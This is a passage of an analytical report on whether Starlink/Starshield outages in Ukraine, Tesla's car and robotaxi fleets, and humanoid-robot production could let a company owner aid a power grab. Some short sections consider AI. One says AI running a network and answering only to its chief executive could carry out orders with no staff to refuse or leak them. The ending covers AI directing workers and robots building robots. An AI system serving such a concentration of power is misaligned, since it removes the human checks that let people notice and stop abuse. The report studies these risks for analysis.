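Musk also argues that the dispute is about ordinary Starlink. Later in October he wrote that Ukraine had broken Starlink's terms by using it for attack drones and that SpaceX had closed this "loophole", according to 24 Chasa's *Пентагонът отказа разследване на прекъсванията на Starlink и Starshield в Украйна*. An adviser to Zelensky rejected the accusation. Musk says the limit on commercial terminals matches the highest legal speed on Ukrainian roads, which he put at about 80 mph, or 129 km/h. Zelensky said on 19 October that connections were failing at speeds from 130 to 161 km/h, depending on the sector. The lower figure is close to Musk's commercial limit, so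 some units may have been flying drones on commercial terminals while others had Starshield. Each man would then be right about some of the drones, but the 161 km/h limit would still be unexplained.

### November and after

Ukraine said the limit returned in November, but only over Russian-occupied land and along the border. Zelensky announced this on 12 November, after Ukrainian forces had recorded the new disruptions for several days. Denys Sienik, Ukraine's senior diplomat in Washington, said that daily tests in different areas gave the same result, and that Ukraine could now intercept jet-powered drones only after they reached territory it controlled (UNIAN's *Democrats in Congress are threatening to cut off funding for SpaceX*). SpaceX denied changing anything and cited a technical issue. If the Ukrainian tests are accurate, the pattern looks much more like a setting than a fault, because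 a fault would be unlikely to follow the front line.

Zelensky objected to the boundary's political meaning as well as its military effect. He said that a restriction that applies only to occupied land partly concedes that the land isn't Ukraine's. Slovo i Dilo's *Маск сделал заявление относительно использования Starlink в Украине* (2026) reports that Ukrainian officials told the Financial Times the White House might have slowed the service to strengthen Russia's position in peace talks. The officials offered no public proof.

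Engadget's *Elon Musk accuses Ukraine of being 'untruthful' about Starshield disruptions* reports that Musk told a New York Times conference on 18 November that anyone who wanted to carry out attacks should use Starshield, which is under the government's control. "But do not ask me as a private individual to make kill decisions", he said. This is a reasonable principle, but refusing a connection is also a decision about who may die if a city's interceptor needs that connection to shoot down a drone.

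By 27 November both services were working normally over land Ukraine held, but the limit remained over occupied territory, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Перебої Starshield можуть завадити Україні стримувати наступ РФ і проводити контратаки*. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, warned that further disruption could make it harder for Ukraine to hold back Russian attacks and launch its own. It relied partly on two sources in Ukraine's military leadership, who reported losing more drones and cancelling missions.

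On 2 December, Rubio offered a new explanation, saying that Starshield wasn't yet operating in Ukraine because the contracts weren't final (Militarnyi, *Rubio*, 2026). A month earlier, Sienik had told reporters that Ukraine's existing Starshield agreement would expire in 2027 and that he wanted to start negotiating the next one (Militarnyi, *Starshield Contract Expires in 2027*, 2026). The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though Rubio may have been talking about a different contract. Also on 2 December, NATO could not tell who had set the limit (Vivdych, *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?*, 2026).

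### Denying a service and using force

Both cases show that the operator of a satellite network can disrupt an army within hours, without sending anyone to the battlefield. Very few private companies have ever been able to do that. Musk said in November that the front would collapse at once if he switched Starlink off. He may be exaggerating, but a speed limit alone caused trouble for Ukrainian units.

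The owner of a satellite network can deny people a service, but this doesn't give him force of his own. He can't seize a government building with communications satellites, however many he owns. At Beryslav, the outage of SpaceX's service left the Ukrainians unable to coordinate, which helped the Russian soldiers who stopped them. Without a Russian army, the outage would have been an inconvenience.

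Withholding service also works only against people who depend on it. Ukraine depends on Starlink because Russia destroyed much of its other communications and no rival network is big enough. The American government has its own military satellites, radios and cables, so withholding Starlink from Washington would give the owner much less power. But the Pentagon is already Starshield's biggest customer, and it would depend more on SpaceX if it used Starshield in place of its own satellites. In March 2025 a senator said he had heard that the military might do this with some planned satellites, according to Druker in *Senator questions canceling planned military satellites in favor of SpaceX* (2025). The Air Force said it had made no decision.

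If most soldiers in a coup wait to see who is winning, a network owner could help plotters by cutting off the units most likely to resist while keeping the plotters connected, though the plotters would still need their own troops. The confusion would matter more than the lost bandwidth. In 2022, Ukrainian soldiers didn't know whether they were facing a technical fault or sabotage, and the public learned of Musk's alleged order almost three years later. In 2026, everyone noticed the slowdown within a day, but seven weeks later nobody had established who ordered it. The bottleneck argument depends on other people noticing a power grab and stopping it, which they may struggle to do if they can see a disruption but can't prove who caused it.

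Supplying satellite service can matter as much as denying it. When Iran shut down the internet during protests in January 2026, some Iranians stayed online through smuggled Starlink terminals, although the government jammed many of them. A network's owner could also keep their own side online during a coup, or connect their own machines without relying on anyone else's phone network. SpaceX therefore already has the communications part of the physical gap covered, but it still needs machines to connect.

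### What governments can do

Governments can limit a network owner's power in several ways. They can own the satellites, as the Pentagon does with part of Starshield. They license the radio frequencies that Starlink needs, and the United States also licenses SpaceX's launches. In a war or national emergency, the Communications Act of 1934 allows an American president to take control of radio stations, with compensation to their owners. No president has tried this on a satellite network.

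Governments can also threaten SpaceX's income. In June 2025, after Trump and Musk fell out in public, the White House ordered a review of SpaceX's federal contracts, which were worth about $22 billion (The Japan Times' *White House reviews SpaceX contracts as Trump-Musk feud simmers* (2025)). But the government needs SpaceX too. During the same quarrel, Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that carries American astronauts, and NASA's lawyers had to work out what they could do. He soon withdrew the threat.

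Himes will probably chair the House Intelligence Committee from January 2027. In November he warned that it couldn't approve money for government systems "that the government will not fully control". As chair, he could demand documents and hold up funding, but American defence relies on some of the systems that would be held up.

Nine senators from both parties had already asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate the October slowdown. He declined and referred them to the Air Force and the Space Force. Two Democratic senators later asked SpaceX to preserve its records and answer questions by 30 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawmakers Press Elon Musk on Who Ordered Ukraine Starshield Slowdown* (2026). A third Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, wants Congress to impose public-interest controls on both services. These constraints are real, but they take months to work, while a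 speed limit takes effect overnight.

Ukraine has begun to look for a replacement for Starlink. When its forces attacked the Crimean Bridge on 17 November, they used a Ukrainian satellite system instead of Starlink or Starshield, according to Slovo i Dilo. One attack doesn't show that this system could support a whole army, and Eutelsat's network is much smaller than Starlink. But every time SpaceX restricts its service, customers have more reason to pay for an alternative, which weakens any later threat to switch the network off. Britain's defence secretary, Wes Streeting, said that the disruptions had "dented confidence and trust" among European defence ministers.

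All these checks work only if the government wants to restrain the owner. If Reuters' account of October is right, somebody in the White House used SpaceX to pressure an ally and left others to argue over who was to blame. A president who wanted to abuse his power might find a private network with a cooperative owner more useful than a military one, because an order to a general leaves a clearer record than a phone call to a chief executive.

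### Did AI make any difference?

AI added nothing to the owner's power in either case. In 2022 SpaceX had no connection to a frontier AI developer, since Musk didn't found xAI until 2023. SpaceX owned xAI in 2026, but none of the competing accounts of the slowdown involves Grok or any other AI model. A person with the right authority can block terminals or set a speed limit using ordinary software.

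Better AI could reduce that power. A drone that can navigate and recognise a target by itself needs less contact with its operator, so SpaceX could not stop it in flight by cutting the connection.

On the other hand, AI could make denial more precise. The speed limit was crude, since it stopped interceptors defending cities as well as drones attacking Russian troops. An AI system that studied how terminals moved might pick out particular units or kinds of mission, and the people affected would find it harder to tell a restriction from a chance failure.

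AI could also replace the employees who carry out the owner's orders. Musk's order in 2022 went through Nicolls and his colleagues, who complied even though some of them were shocked. They were a weak check on him, but three people familiar with the order eventually described it to Reuters. If AI systems ran the network and answered only to the chief executive, he could give the same order without any engineers to refuse it or tell a reporter.

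## What could a fleet of connected and self-driving cars add?

People who argue about Tesla's fleet often conflate the cars that customers own, the robotaxis that Tesla operates, and the factories that make both. Robotaxis carry paying passengers without a human driver in the car. Tesla has delivered more than 10 million cars, but in mid-November 2026 it had only about 1,500 registered for driverless use in Texas, its main robotaxi market. Alphabet's Waymo runs a much larger robotaxi service, but it buys its cars from other manufacturers and adds its own sensors and computers.

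### Customers' cars

The 10 million figure comes from The Standard's *Musk's Tesla revenue beats estimates as deliveries rebound, energy storage grows* (2026) and counts deliveries, so it includes cars that have since been scrapped. Most are probably still on the road, because Tesla sold the great majority of them after 2020. Tesla can send new software to these cars while they are parked.

Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, steers and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026) puts active subscriptions at 1.74 million at the end of September, 67% more than a year earlier.

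For now, these cars mainly give Tesla data. Its current models carry several cameras, and 24tv.ua's *Tesla запустила роботаксі Cybercab у США та готує його демонстрацію в Китаї* (2026) reports that every day the company's systems collect the equivalent of 500 years of nonstop driving by one person. That is about 4.4 million hours, or roughly half an hour for each Tesla on the road. The figure looks like an estimate of all driving by Teslas, and the company probably receives video of only a small part of it.

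The data could help train robots as well as cars. Tesla says in its *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) that the same infrastructure and AI software underpin its robotaxis and its future robotics business. This is plausible for recognising objects and planning a route around them, but much less so for using hands, because motorway footage doesn't show people doing manual tasks such as tightening bolts.

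The cars' cameras can also be used to watch people. After a Cybertruck exploded outside a Trump hotel in Las Vegas in January 2025, Tesla gave the police information about the vehicle and video from charging stations where it had stopped. Reuters reported in 2023 that Tesla employees had shared customers' private recordings in an internal chat. A company that could search millions of cameras for a general's number plate would have a powerful tool for a coup, although there is no public evidence that Tesla does anything like this.

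Customers' cars would matter more if they could drive themselves. Tesla hopes to let some of these cars join its robotaxi service without a supervising driver around the second quarter of 2027, according to Engadget's *Tesla plans to start selling Cybercabs by the end of the year* (2026). Tesla has already built and sold these cars, so the bottleneck argument, that physical means are slow to build, applies less to them. If an update could make every subscriber's car driverless, the fleet would grow more than a thousandfold.

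There are good reasons to doubt this will happen soon. In 2019 Musk predicted a million robotaxis for the following year. He has since conceded that cars with Tesla's older onboard computer need new hardware to drive unsupervised. Tesla's head of AI says that both the software and regulators are limiting a wider launch, according to UA.News' *Tesla to roll out Cybercab in Dallas next month*.

### The robotaxis

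Waymo had more than 4,000 robotaxis in October, according to UA.News, and Compton counted 14 cities on 2 September in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). Tesla's best figures come from the Texas vehicle register, summarised in Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), though a registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) covers rides and mileage across the whole service in February, and Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) analyses them for California in the third quarter.

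| | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | 1,507 registered in Texas, plus small fleets in Florida | More than 4,000 |
| Cities | Five in Texas and three in Florida | 14 in early September |
| Distance driven | About 2 million miles in total by the end of September | About 2.5 million miles a week in California alone |
| Rides | No figure for paid miles since October | More than 400,000 a week in February; about 357,000 a week in California alone in September |
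| Maker of the cars | Tesla | Jaguar and the Chinese company Zeekr |

Waymo has far more experience, but Tesla may be able to add cars faster because it makes them. Just over half of its registered cars in Texas are Cybercabs, two-seaters without a steering wheel or pedals. Tesla started carrying passengers in them in Austin on 3 September, had more than 300 there about a month later, and opened the service in Dallas on 19 November. It has begun inviting a few customers to buy one, but Teslarati expects the company to keep most of them (*Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas*, 2026).

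The location of the cars matters too. Bloomberg estimated that Waymo had more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). Waymo had no commercial service in Washington then, and its largest fleets were thousands of kilometres from the federal government.

### What keeps a robotaxi moving

Robotaxis still depend on people. When Waymo's software can't determine what to do, it sends a request to a remote worker, who can offer advice but can't steer the car. In February Waymo had about 70 of these workers on duty at a time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half of its remote workforce is in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

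Seven companies refused to tell Senator Edward Markey how often their remote staff help a car, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. California data show that Waymo's staff helped stopped cars there 161,824 times between July and September, about once every 200 miles. Tesla's remote workers can also take over a car and drive it at up to 10 mph. Several companies design their cars to pull over if they lose contact with the remote staff.

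Markey fears that hostile actors could storm an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control" of thousands of vehicles, according to MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026). That seems exaggerated for Waymo's cars, because their software can reject advice, though it doesn't always reject bad advice. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it wrong information. The company's own leadership is a more serious concern, because it could order a change to the software in every car without using the remote centre.

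The cars also need depots, where workers clean, repair and charge them. Tesla is in a stronger position here, since it had 82,357 fast-charging connectors worldwide at the end of June, but it still relies on power companies for electricity. Both fleets use mobile networks to reach their staff, though a merger with SpaceX might let Tesla's cars use Starlink instead.

Finally, a robotaxi company needs permits. Waymo won approval for its most recent large expansion in California only in August 2026, after San Diego's public transport operator protested and the state's utilities commission demanded more information on child passengers and safety during disruptions (CPUC, 2026). The federal road safety agency started investigating Tesla's Cybercab within hours of the car's launch because it has no brake pedal or side mirrors. Tesla says the car meets the rules.

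Regulators can also take a whole fleet off the road. In October 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise halted driverless operations nationwide within days, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis the next year.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark and some mobile networks failed, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) says 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

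The cars' software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and the cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the software sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go, and the car waited for the reply. This works well when one light fails, but by about 5 p.m. the requests were arriving much faster than usual, replies were slow, and some cars were stopped at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

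The company recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car couldn't continue without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. San Francisco's transportation authority, SFCTA, writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars. Its count of at least 63 manual retrievals fits Waymo's percentage. SFCTA also reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. A Stanford CIS commentary points out that some robotaxis were blocking each other.

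Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The software may have been partly at fault, since Waymo's engineers had chosen to make the cars wait. But he is right that the driving itself mostly worked. Waymo didn't have enough people to answer the questions, and it kept taking passengers for almost an hour after the backlog began.

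Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden surges in requests for help and a way to tell cars that a district has lost power, so that they request help less often. The next power cut may well go better. The underlying problem is harder to fix, because one worker can look after 43 cars only if the cars need help at different times. In a coup or a war, most of them would probably need it at once. AI that needed no remote help would remove this weakness, but the cars would still need charging and repairs.

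### Cars as a security risk

Governments already treat connected cars as a security matter, mostly when they come from a rival country. In 2021 China restricted the use of Teslas by military staff and employees of important state companies, because it feared the cars' cameras could send sensitive images abroad. The next year the seaside district of Beidaihe, where Communist Party leaders hold their summer retreat, banned Teslas from its roads for two months. Tesla now stores the data from its Chinese cars in China. In 2024 a Chinese industry body found that the models Tesla makes in Shanghai met national data rules, and some local authorities then lifted their restrictions.

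The United States has gone further. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule that bans cars with certain connection or self-driving software from companies tied to China or Russia, starting with the 2027 model year. A ban on connection hardware follows for 2030 models. The department was worried about spying and about someone abroad taking control of cars on American roads.

So governments notice that a car fleet can be dangerous and act before anyone has misused one. This supports the last step of the bottleneck argument, but only for foreign companies. The American rule doesn't restrict what Tesla's chief executive can do with Teslas in the United States, and the Chinese restrictions protect only China.

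### What the cars could do in a power grab

Driverless transport would add very little. Soldiers already have trucks, and anyone else who wants to move a few hundred people can hire buses. Robotaxis would help plotters who couldn't find willing drivers, but the plotters would still have to recruit the people being driven.

Blocking roads is a more realistic use. In San Francisco, at least three stalled cars accidentally held up emergency services. An owner who deliberately stopped several hundred at bridges and junctions could delay the police for an hour or two. A Cybercab would be awkward to clear because it has no steering wheel, but an empty one weighs only about 1.4 tonnes, so an armoured vehicle could push it aside. Everyone would also know who owned the cars.

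The cars also cannot defend themselves. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, people set several Waymo cars on fire, and the company withdrew its cars from the area. Hubbard notes that ridership in California stayed down until September.

A fleet of cars fills almost none of the physical gap by itself, since cars can't guard a door or arrest anyone. It could be more useful for surveillance, where customers' cars would matter more than robotaxis because there are so many more of them.

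Tesla's factories could do more. By 苏's figures for each site, the company has the equipment to build at least 2.5 million vehicles a year. It built 1.65 million in 2025 with more than 100,000 employees, according to the Los Angeles Times, so about a third of that capacity may be spare. Tesla knows how to buy batteries and motors in huge numbers and assemble them cheaply, and it is already replacing one car line in California with a line for humanoid robots.

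A factory would still be of little use in a sudden seizure of power, because its workers would notice a change of product and it needs suppliers in many countries. More than half of Tesla's car-making capacity is in Shanghai and Berlin, where foreign governments could close the plants. The American factories could still make over a million cars a year, hundreds of times as many as Tesla has registered for driverless use in Texas.

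## How many robots do these companies have, and how fast could they build more?

Tesla hasn't disclosed how many of its Optimus humanoid robots it has built. In October 2026 it announced that production had begun in Fremont, California, in the space where it used to make Model S and Model X cars. But *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) notes that Tesla left the Optimus cell blank in its table of factory capacity and gave no figures for output, orders or sales. Tesla still hadn't given a count on the day of its 3 December shareholders' meeting, according to *Tesla Aktie*, an article on a German investment site.

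*Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) reported in September that Tesla was building several hundred Optimus robots a week. This is the latest figure, but it is shaky because it relies on another outlet's reporting. Even 200 a week would be about 10,400 a year. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that only about 16,000 humanoids were made worldwide in 2025.

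### What Tesla's robots can do

Tesla has missed its robot targets before. It planned to build 5,000 robots in 2025 and 50,000 in 2026. The investment site Longport says Musk reportedly gave up the first target mainly because of problems with the robot's hand. Tesla can't meet the second either, since 500 a week all year would make only 26,000. Musk now wants 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). To get there from 200 or 300 a week, Tesla would have to double its output about every ten weeks for more than a year. Musk said it would take "at least a year and maybe a little longer" (cash.ch's *Musk schwärmt nach Tesla-Gewinneinbruch von Robotern*, translated from German).

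A finished robot may not be able to do a job. In January 2026, Musk told investors that Optimus wasn't yet doing a significant amount of work in Tesla's own plants. By September, according to Lambert, Optimus's hands were still breaking and its AI struggled with tasks it hadn't been trained on.

Tesla will mostly use its first production robots to collect training data in an internal programme called Optimus Academy before they start factory work, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). The academy needs 10,000 to 20,000 robots. Building that many at several hundred a week would take between six months and two years.

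Demonstrations are hard to interpret because a person may be controlling the robot remotely (teleoperation). At a Tesla event in October 2024, Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests with considerable help from remote operators. In December 2025, an Optimus fell over backwards in Miami, and its hands moved so much like those of someone taking off a headset that viewers suspected an operator had just left. Tesla has also published videos of Optimus doing chores, such as putting rubbish in a bin, that it says the robot did by itself. These videos are better evidence, but Tesla chooses which ones to publish, and nobody outside the company knows how many attempts failed.

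Musk told shareholders at the December meeting that demonstrations are fairly easy and that the hard part is making a robot that works for a long time without an engineer looking after it (财联社's *特斯拉股东会实录* (2026)). A robot's hand has to be both nimble and durable, since it can't repair itself as a human hand does. He expects Tesla to have a useful robot it can make at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, and to make its first deliveries to other companies at about the same time.

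### Everyone else's robots

Google DeepMind doesn't manufacture humanoids. Its Gemini Robotics models turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into commands for a robot's motors. DeepMind says that skills a model learns on one robot can carry over to another with a different body, so it doesn't have to depend on a single manufacturer. Its partners include Apptronik, a Texan humanoid maker in which Google has invested, and Boston Dynamics, which Google once owned and is now mostly owned by the carmaker Hyundai. In January 2026 DeepMind and Boston Dynamics agreed to develop AI for the Atlas humanoid. Hyundai plans a factory that could make 30,000 robots a year by 2028, but Hyundai would decide who gets them.

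Meta has no humanoid on sale. Its researchers have published a model, V-JEPA 2, that they trained on more than a million hours of video and then on only 62 hours of robot recordings. In laboratories that were not in its training data, it could direct a robot arm to pick up an unfamiliar object and put it somewhere else. Meta reported success rates of 65 to 80%. That is impressive for so little robot data, but a failure rate of 20 to 35% is too high for warehouse work.

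Amazon has more robots than any other AI developer. It deployed its millionth in mid-2025, and its robots work in more than 300 buildings. Most are low wheeled machines that carry shelves or carts across flat floors, and Amazon uses an AI model called DeepFleet to route them. A newer robot arm, Vulcan, has a sense of touch and can handle about three-quarters of the kinds of items in the warehouses where it works. The fleet is unsuited to almost anything outside a warehouse, since most of the machines couldn't get over a kerb.

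Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoids. The research firm Omdia estimated that AgiBot shipped about 5,200 in 2025, Unitree 4,200 and UBTech 1,000, compared with about 150 for Tesla. These counts are rough, since Unitree's own figure is more than 5,500. Unitree is also the largest maker of four-legged robots, with about 40% of the market. Denain and Rivière write that Chinese manufacturers have cut the price of four-legged robots by more than 90% compared with Boston Dynamics, to about $1,600 for the cheapest.

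Most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity, because few of the machines can do much productive work. In one of the better examples of such work, robots from the American company Figure spent much of 2025 on a single task at a BMW plant in South Carolina. Figure says they loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or a little over one a minute.

| Company | Robots made or in use | Best evidence of useful work |
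|---|---|---|
| Tesla | No official count; several hundred a week reported in September 2026 | Little so far, mostly training |
| Google | None of its own at scale | Models in partners' robots |
| Meta | No humanoid on sale | Laboratory tests |
| Amazon | More than a million | Daily work in warehouses |
| AgiBot | About 5,200 humanoids shipped in 2025 | Early factory and service jobs |
| Unitree | Between 4,200 and 5,500 humanoids shipped in 2025 | Mostly research, education and shows |

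### What the production trend suggests

Denain and Rivière examine how fast robot production could grow, first from past growth and then from factories and parts. Their figures for 2025 show that the humanoid industry is small compared with the industries for other kinds of robot.

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
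| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | About 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | About 3.5 years |

If these trends continued, the world would have about 75 million humanoids in 2031. The industry is tiny now, but output that doubles every six months quadruples every year and grows about 4,000-fold in six years.

The researchers call the humanoid projection "much more speculative" than the others. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from half a million to a million. Current sales are also a poor guide to future demand, because a university that buys two humanoids for its robotics department won't buy eight next year and thirty-two the year after. Sales can keep quadrupling only if the robots become useful enough for ordinary employers to want them.

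To estimate how factories would respond if demand for robots suddenly jumped, Denain and Rivière looked at goods for which demand had jumped, mostly in wartime, and compared annual output growth before and after. American fighter plane production was multiplying by 1.25 each year before the Second World War effort and by 2.8 each year during it, so the annual growth factor became about 2.2 times as large. For Soviet tanks, it became about 1.4 times as large.

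They use 1.4 to 2.2 as their range. This leaves out American synthetic rubber, which did far better because it started from almost nothing, and the small drones used in Ukraine, which did worse. They then imagine a surge in demand at the end of 2027:

1. The world is making about 200,000 humanoids a year by then, and growth has slowed to a doubling every nine months, or about 2.5 times a year.
2. The surge multiplies that growth by 1.4 to 2.2, which makes it 3.5 to 5.5 times a year.
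3. Three years at that pace would bring output to between 10 and 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

Their second method starts from what manufacturers would have to build and buy, and it gives lower numbers. They think the industry could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million robots a year by the end of 2030 and could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million. Exceeding 15 million would require things to go unusually well. The lower figures deserve more weight because robot production can't grow at a wartime rate unless the supply of parts, such as gears, keeps up.

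Both methods assume that ordinary engineers and managers are in charge and that robots don't help build other robots. Anyone who expects superhuman AI to run the factories will find the numbers too low. The surge also depends on robots that can do most manual work, which may not exist by 2027.

### From 10,000 robots to a million

The table starts from Tesla's reported output of about 10,000 robots a year and shows how many robots a company would have built in total under three growth rates. The middle rate matches the recent world trend for humanoids.

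| End of year | Output doubles yearly | Output quadruples yearly | Output grows tenfold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 30,000 | 50,000 | 110,000 |
| 3 | 70,000 | 210,000 | 1.1 million |
| 4 | 150,000 | 850,000 | 11 million |
| 5 | 310,000 | 3.4 million | 111 million |
| 6 | 630,000 | 13.7 million | 1.1 billion |
| 7 | 1.3 million | 54.6 million | 11 billion |

The total passes a million in the seventh year if output doubles each year, in the fifth if it quadruples and in the third if it grows tenfold. With tenfold growth, there would be more robots than people by the seventh year, so nobody could sustain that rate for long.

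These totals include robots that have worn out. If each robot lasted only a year, the working fleet would be no bigger than the latest year's output, and a company whose output doubled yearly would not have a million in service until the eighth year. On that path, poor durability would delay the company by about a year and add a great deal of expense. Amazon's experience provides a check on all three columns. In 2012 it bought the company that invented its shelf-carrying robots, which already worked well, and it took 13 years to reach a million.

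A few thousand robots might be enough for a power grab, though, if they could hold a building. Tesla could build that many within months. But the robots' hands break during factory work, and in a power grab they would also face soldiers with rifles.

### Parts, magnets and batteries

Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and Tesla can only build as many robots as the scarcest part allows. The scarcest parts are probably precision reducers, the sets of gears between a motor and a joint. A reducer turns a motor's fast, weak spin into slower, stronger motion, so that a small motor can lift a heavy arm. A typical humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers.

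Denain and Rivière calculate how many humanoids the world's present supply could support:

- Factories make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, which go into joints that carry weight. At six per robot, they are enough for 500,000 humanoids.
- They make about 2 million cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows. At four per robot, these are also enough for 500,000.

Those ceilings assume that one company gets all the reducers, although industrial robots need them too. The company would hit the ceiling in the seventh year on the doubling path above and in the third on the tenfold path, which leaves suppliers much less time to expand. Making reducers doesn't require the extreme conditions of a chip factory, and Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030. A sudden rise in demand might increase it 10 to 30 times. But Tesla has chosen an unusually complicated hand,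 and if other makers do the same, each robot could need at least three times as many reducers.

Motors are a smaller problem, since the world makes enough suitable ones for about 4.5 million humanoids a year. The magnets inside them are a bigger problem because the best are made with rare earth metals, and China produces about nine-tenths of them and has controlled exports of several types since April 2025. Chinese limits on magnets were among the unsolved problems that Musk listed in October, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026). Motors without rare earths are usually heavier, which is a disadvantage in a robot's arm. The Chinese government can therefore slow Optimus production by restricting magnet exports.

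Battery supply would barely limit robot production until companies were building very large numbers. An early Optimus had a 2.3-kilowatt-hour battery, so a million such robots would use about 0.1% of the 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries the world makes each year. Tesla says battery supply limits how many cars it can build, but one car's battery could supply about 30 robots.

Chinese suppliers have a wider advantage because their factories are close to robot assemblers and customers, which lets them change designs quickly. Tesla found no existing supply chain for humanoids and is making many parts itself. It also makes almost all of its production equipment, according to 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026). Making these itself reduces Tesla's dependence on China but slows it down at first, because its engineers have to design both the robot and the machines that make it.

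However a company tries to build more robots, it is limited by how well they work. If Optimus can't do useful work, customers won't pay for it and Tesla will eventually stop building it, even if it can buy enough gears. Better AI might improve existing robots, as Ajeya Cotra expects. But Tesla is still changing parts of the design and plans to fit a much faster chip in 2027, so some of the robots it has already made may lack the computing power to run a better model.

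Drones would serve anyone who wanted machines for violence better than humanoids would. They don't need precision reducers or, as Ukraine showed, purpose-built factories. Production there started in small workshops and grew to more than 2 million a year. Denain and Rivière think the world could make 100 to 200 million drones of all kinds a year by the end of 2030 without running into hard limits. Musk's companies don't sell drones, and Alphabet's Wing has only a delivery fleet, so the cross-holdings are weakest in the kind of robot that armies use. But learning to make drones would presumably take Tesla much less time than learning to make humanoids.

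### Could car factories make a billion robots a year?

A much bolder estimate is that converted car factories could make a billion humanoids a year within five years. It is based mostly on comparing weights. The world makes about 90 million vehicles a year, typically weighing about 1.5 tonnes each, or 135 million tonnes in total. If a humanoid weighs perhaps 70 kilograms, the same tonnage would make about 1.9 billion of them, so about half of the world's car factories would be enough. The precedent is the Second World War, when American car companies switched to making tanks and aircraft.

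Weight is a crude measure, because a robot has far more joints, motors and sensors per kilogram than a car. Floor space gives a very different answer. Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid factory makes about 0.09 robots a year per square foot, while a car factory makes about 0.1 cars. At that rate, converting every car plant in the world would yield about 80 million robots a year.

Their figure is uncertain too. It is based on Agility's factory in Oregon, which makes between 150 and 500 humanoids a year. Agility hopes to make 10,000 a year there, and Denain and Rivière assume it will make 6,000, at least 12 times its current output.

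Tesla's plans are much closer to the bold estimate. The old Model S and Model X lines in Fremont could make about 100,000 cars a year, and Tesla designed the robot line in the same space to make a million robots a year. If that works, factory space that made one car can make ten robots, and the world's car plants could make nearly a billion robots a year. Tesla's second robot factory, in Austin, has a planned capacity of 10 million a year, according to iProfesional's *Musk quiere 20.000 robots Optimus por semana*. Denain and Rivière calculate that making that many would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's existing one in Texas. One of these calculations is badly wrong, and Fremont's output will probably show which by 2028. Its reported output is now about 1% of its designed capacity.

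The strongest objection to the figure of a billion robots a year is the supply of parts. The current supply of reducers would cover 500,000 robots, or 0.05% of that number. At 2.3 kilowatt-hours per robot, a billion robots would also need more battery capacity than the world now makes in a year. To go from 10,000 robots a year to a billion in five years, production would have to grow tenfold every year. Synthetic rubber, the fastest-growing of the wartime cases, grew less than fivefold a year.

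People would also still want cars, and robots need maintenance. A robot that works 20 hours a day wears out its joints about as fast as a car driven 300,000 miles a year wears out its engine. A billion robots would need millions of mechanics unless the robots could repair each other.

Defenders of the estimate reply that a robot able to do a worker's job for a few dollars a day would be so profitable that companies would spend whatever it took to remove the shortages. Companies might also have AI that could plan the work far better than any human manager. Even if they converted only half of the planned factories, defenders add, they would still produce half a billion robots. These arguments make very fast growth more believable, but they assume that companies already have such capable robots and AI managers, and developing those is most of the problem.

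### When robots build robots

The longest-term argument for fast growth is that robots could build more robots, a process called the industrial explosion. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which its publisher describes as a rough research note, divides this process into three stages.

In the first, AI directs human workers. Workers might wear cameras and microphones, and the AI would use what these recorded to tell each person what to do next and to plan whole factories. Forethought estimates that better workers would double physical output, better-run companies would triple it, and people moving from office jobs to manual ones would double it again. Together, these changes would raise output about tenfold without any new robots.

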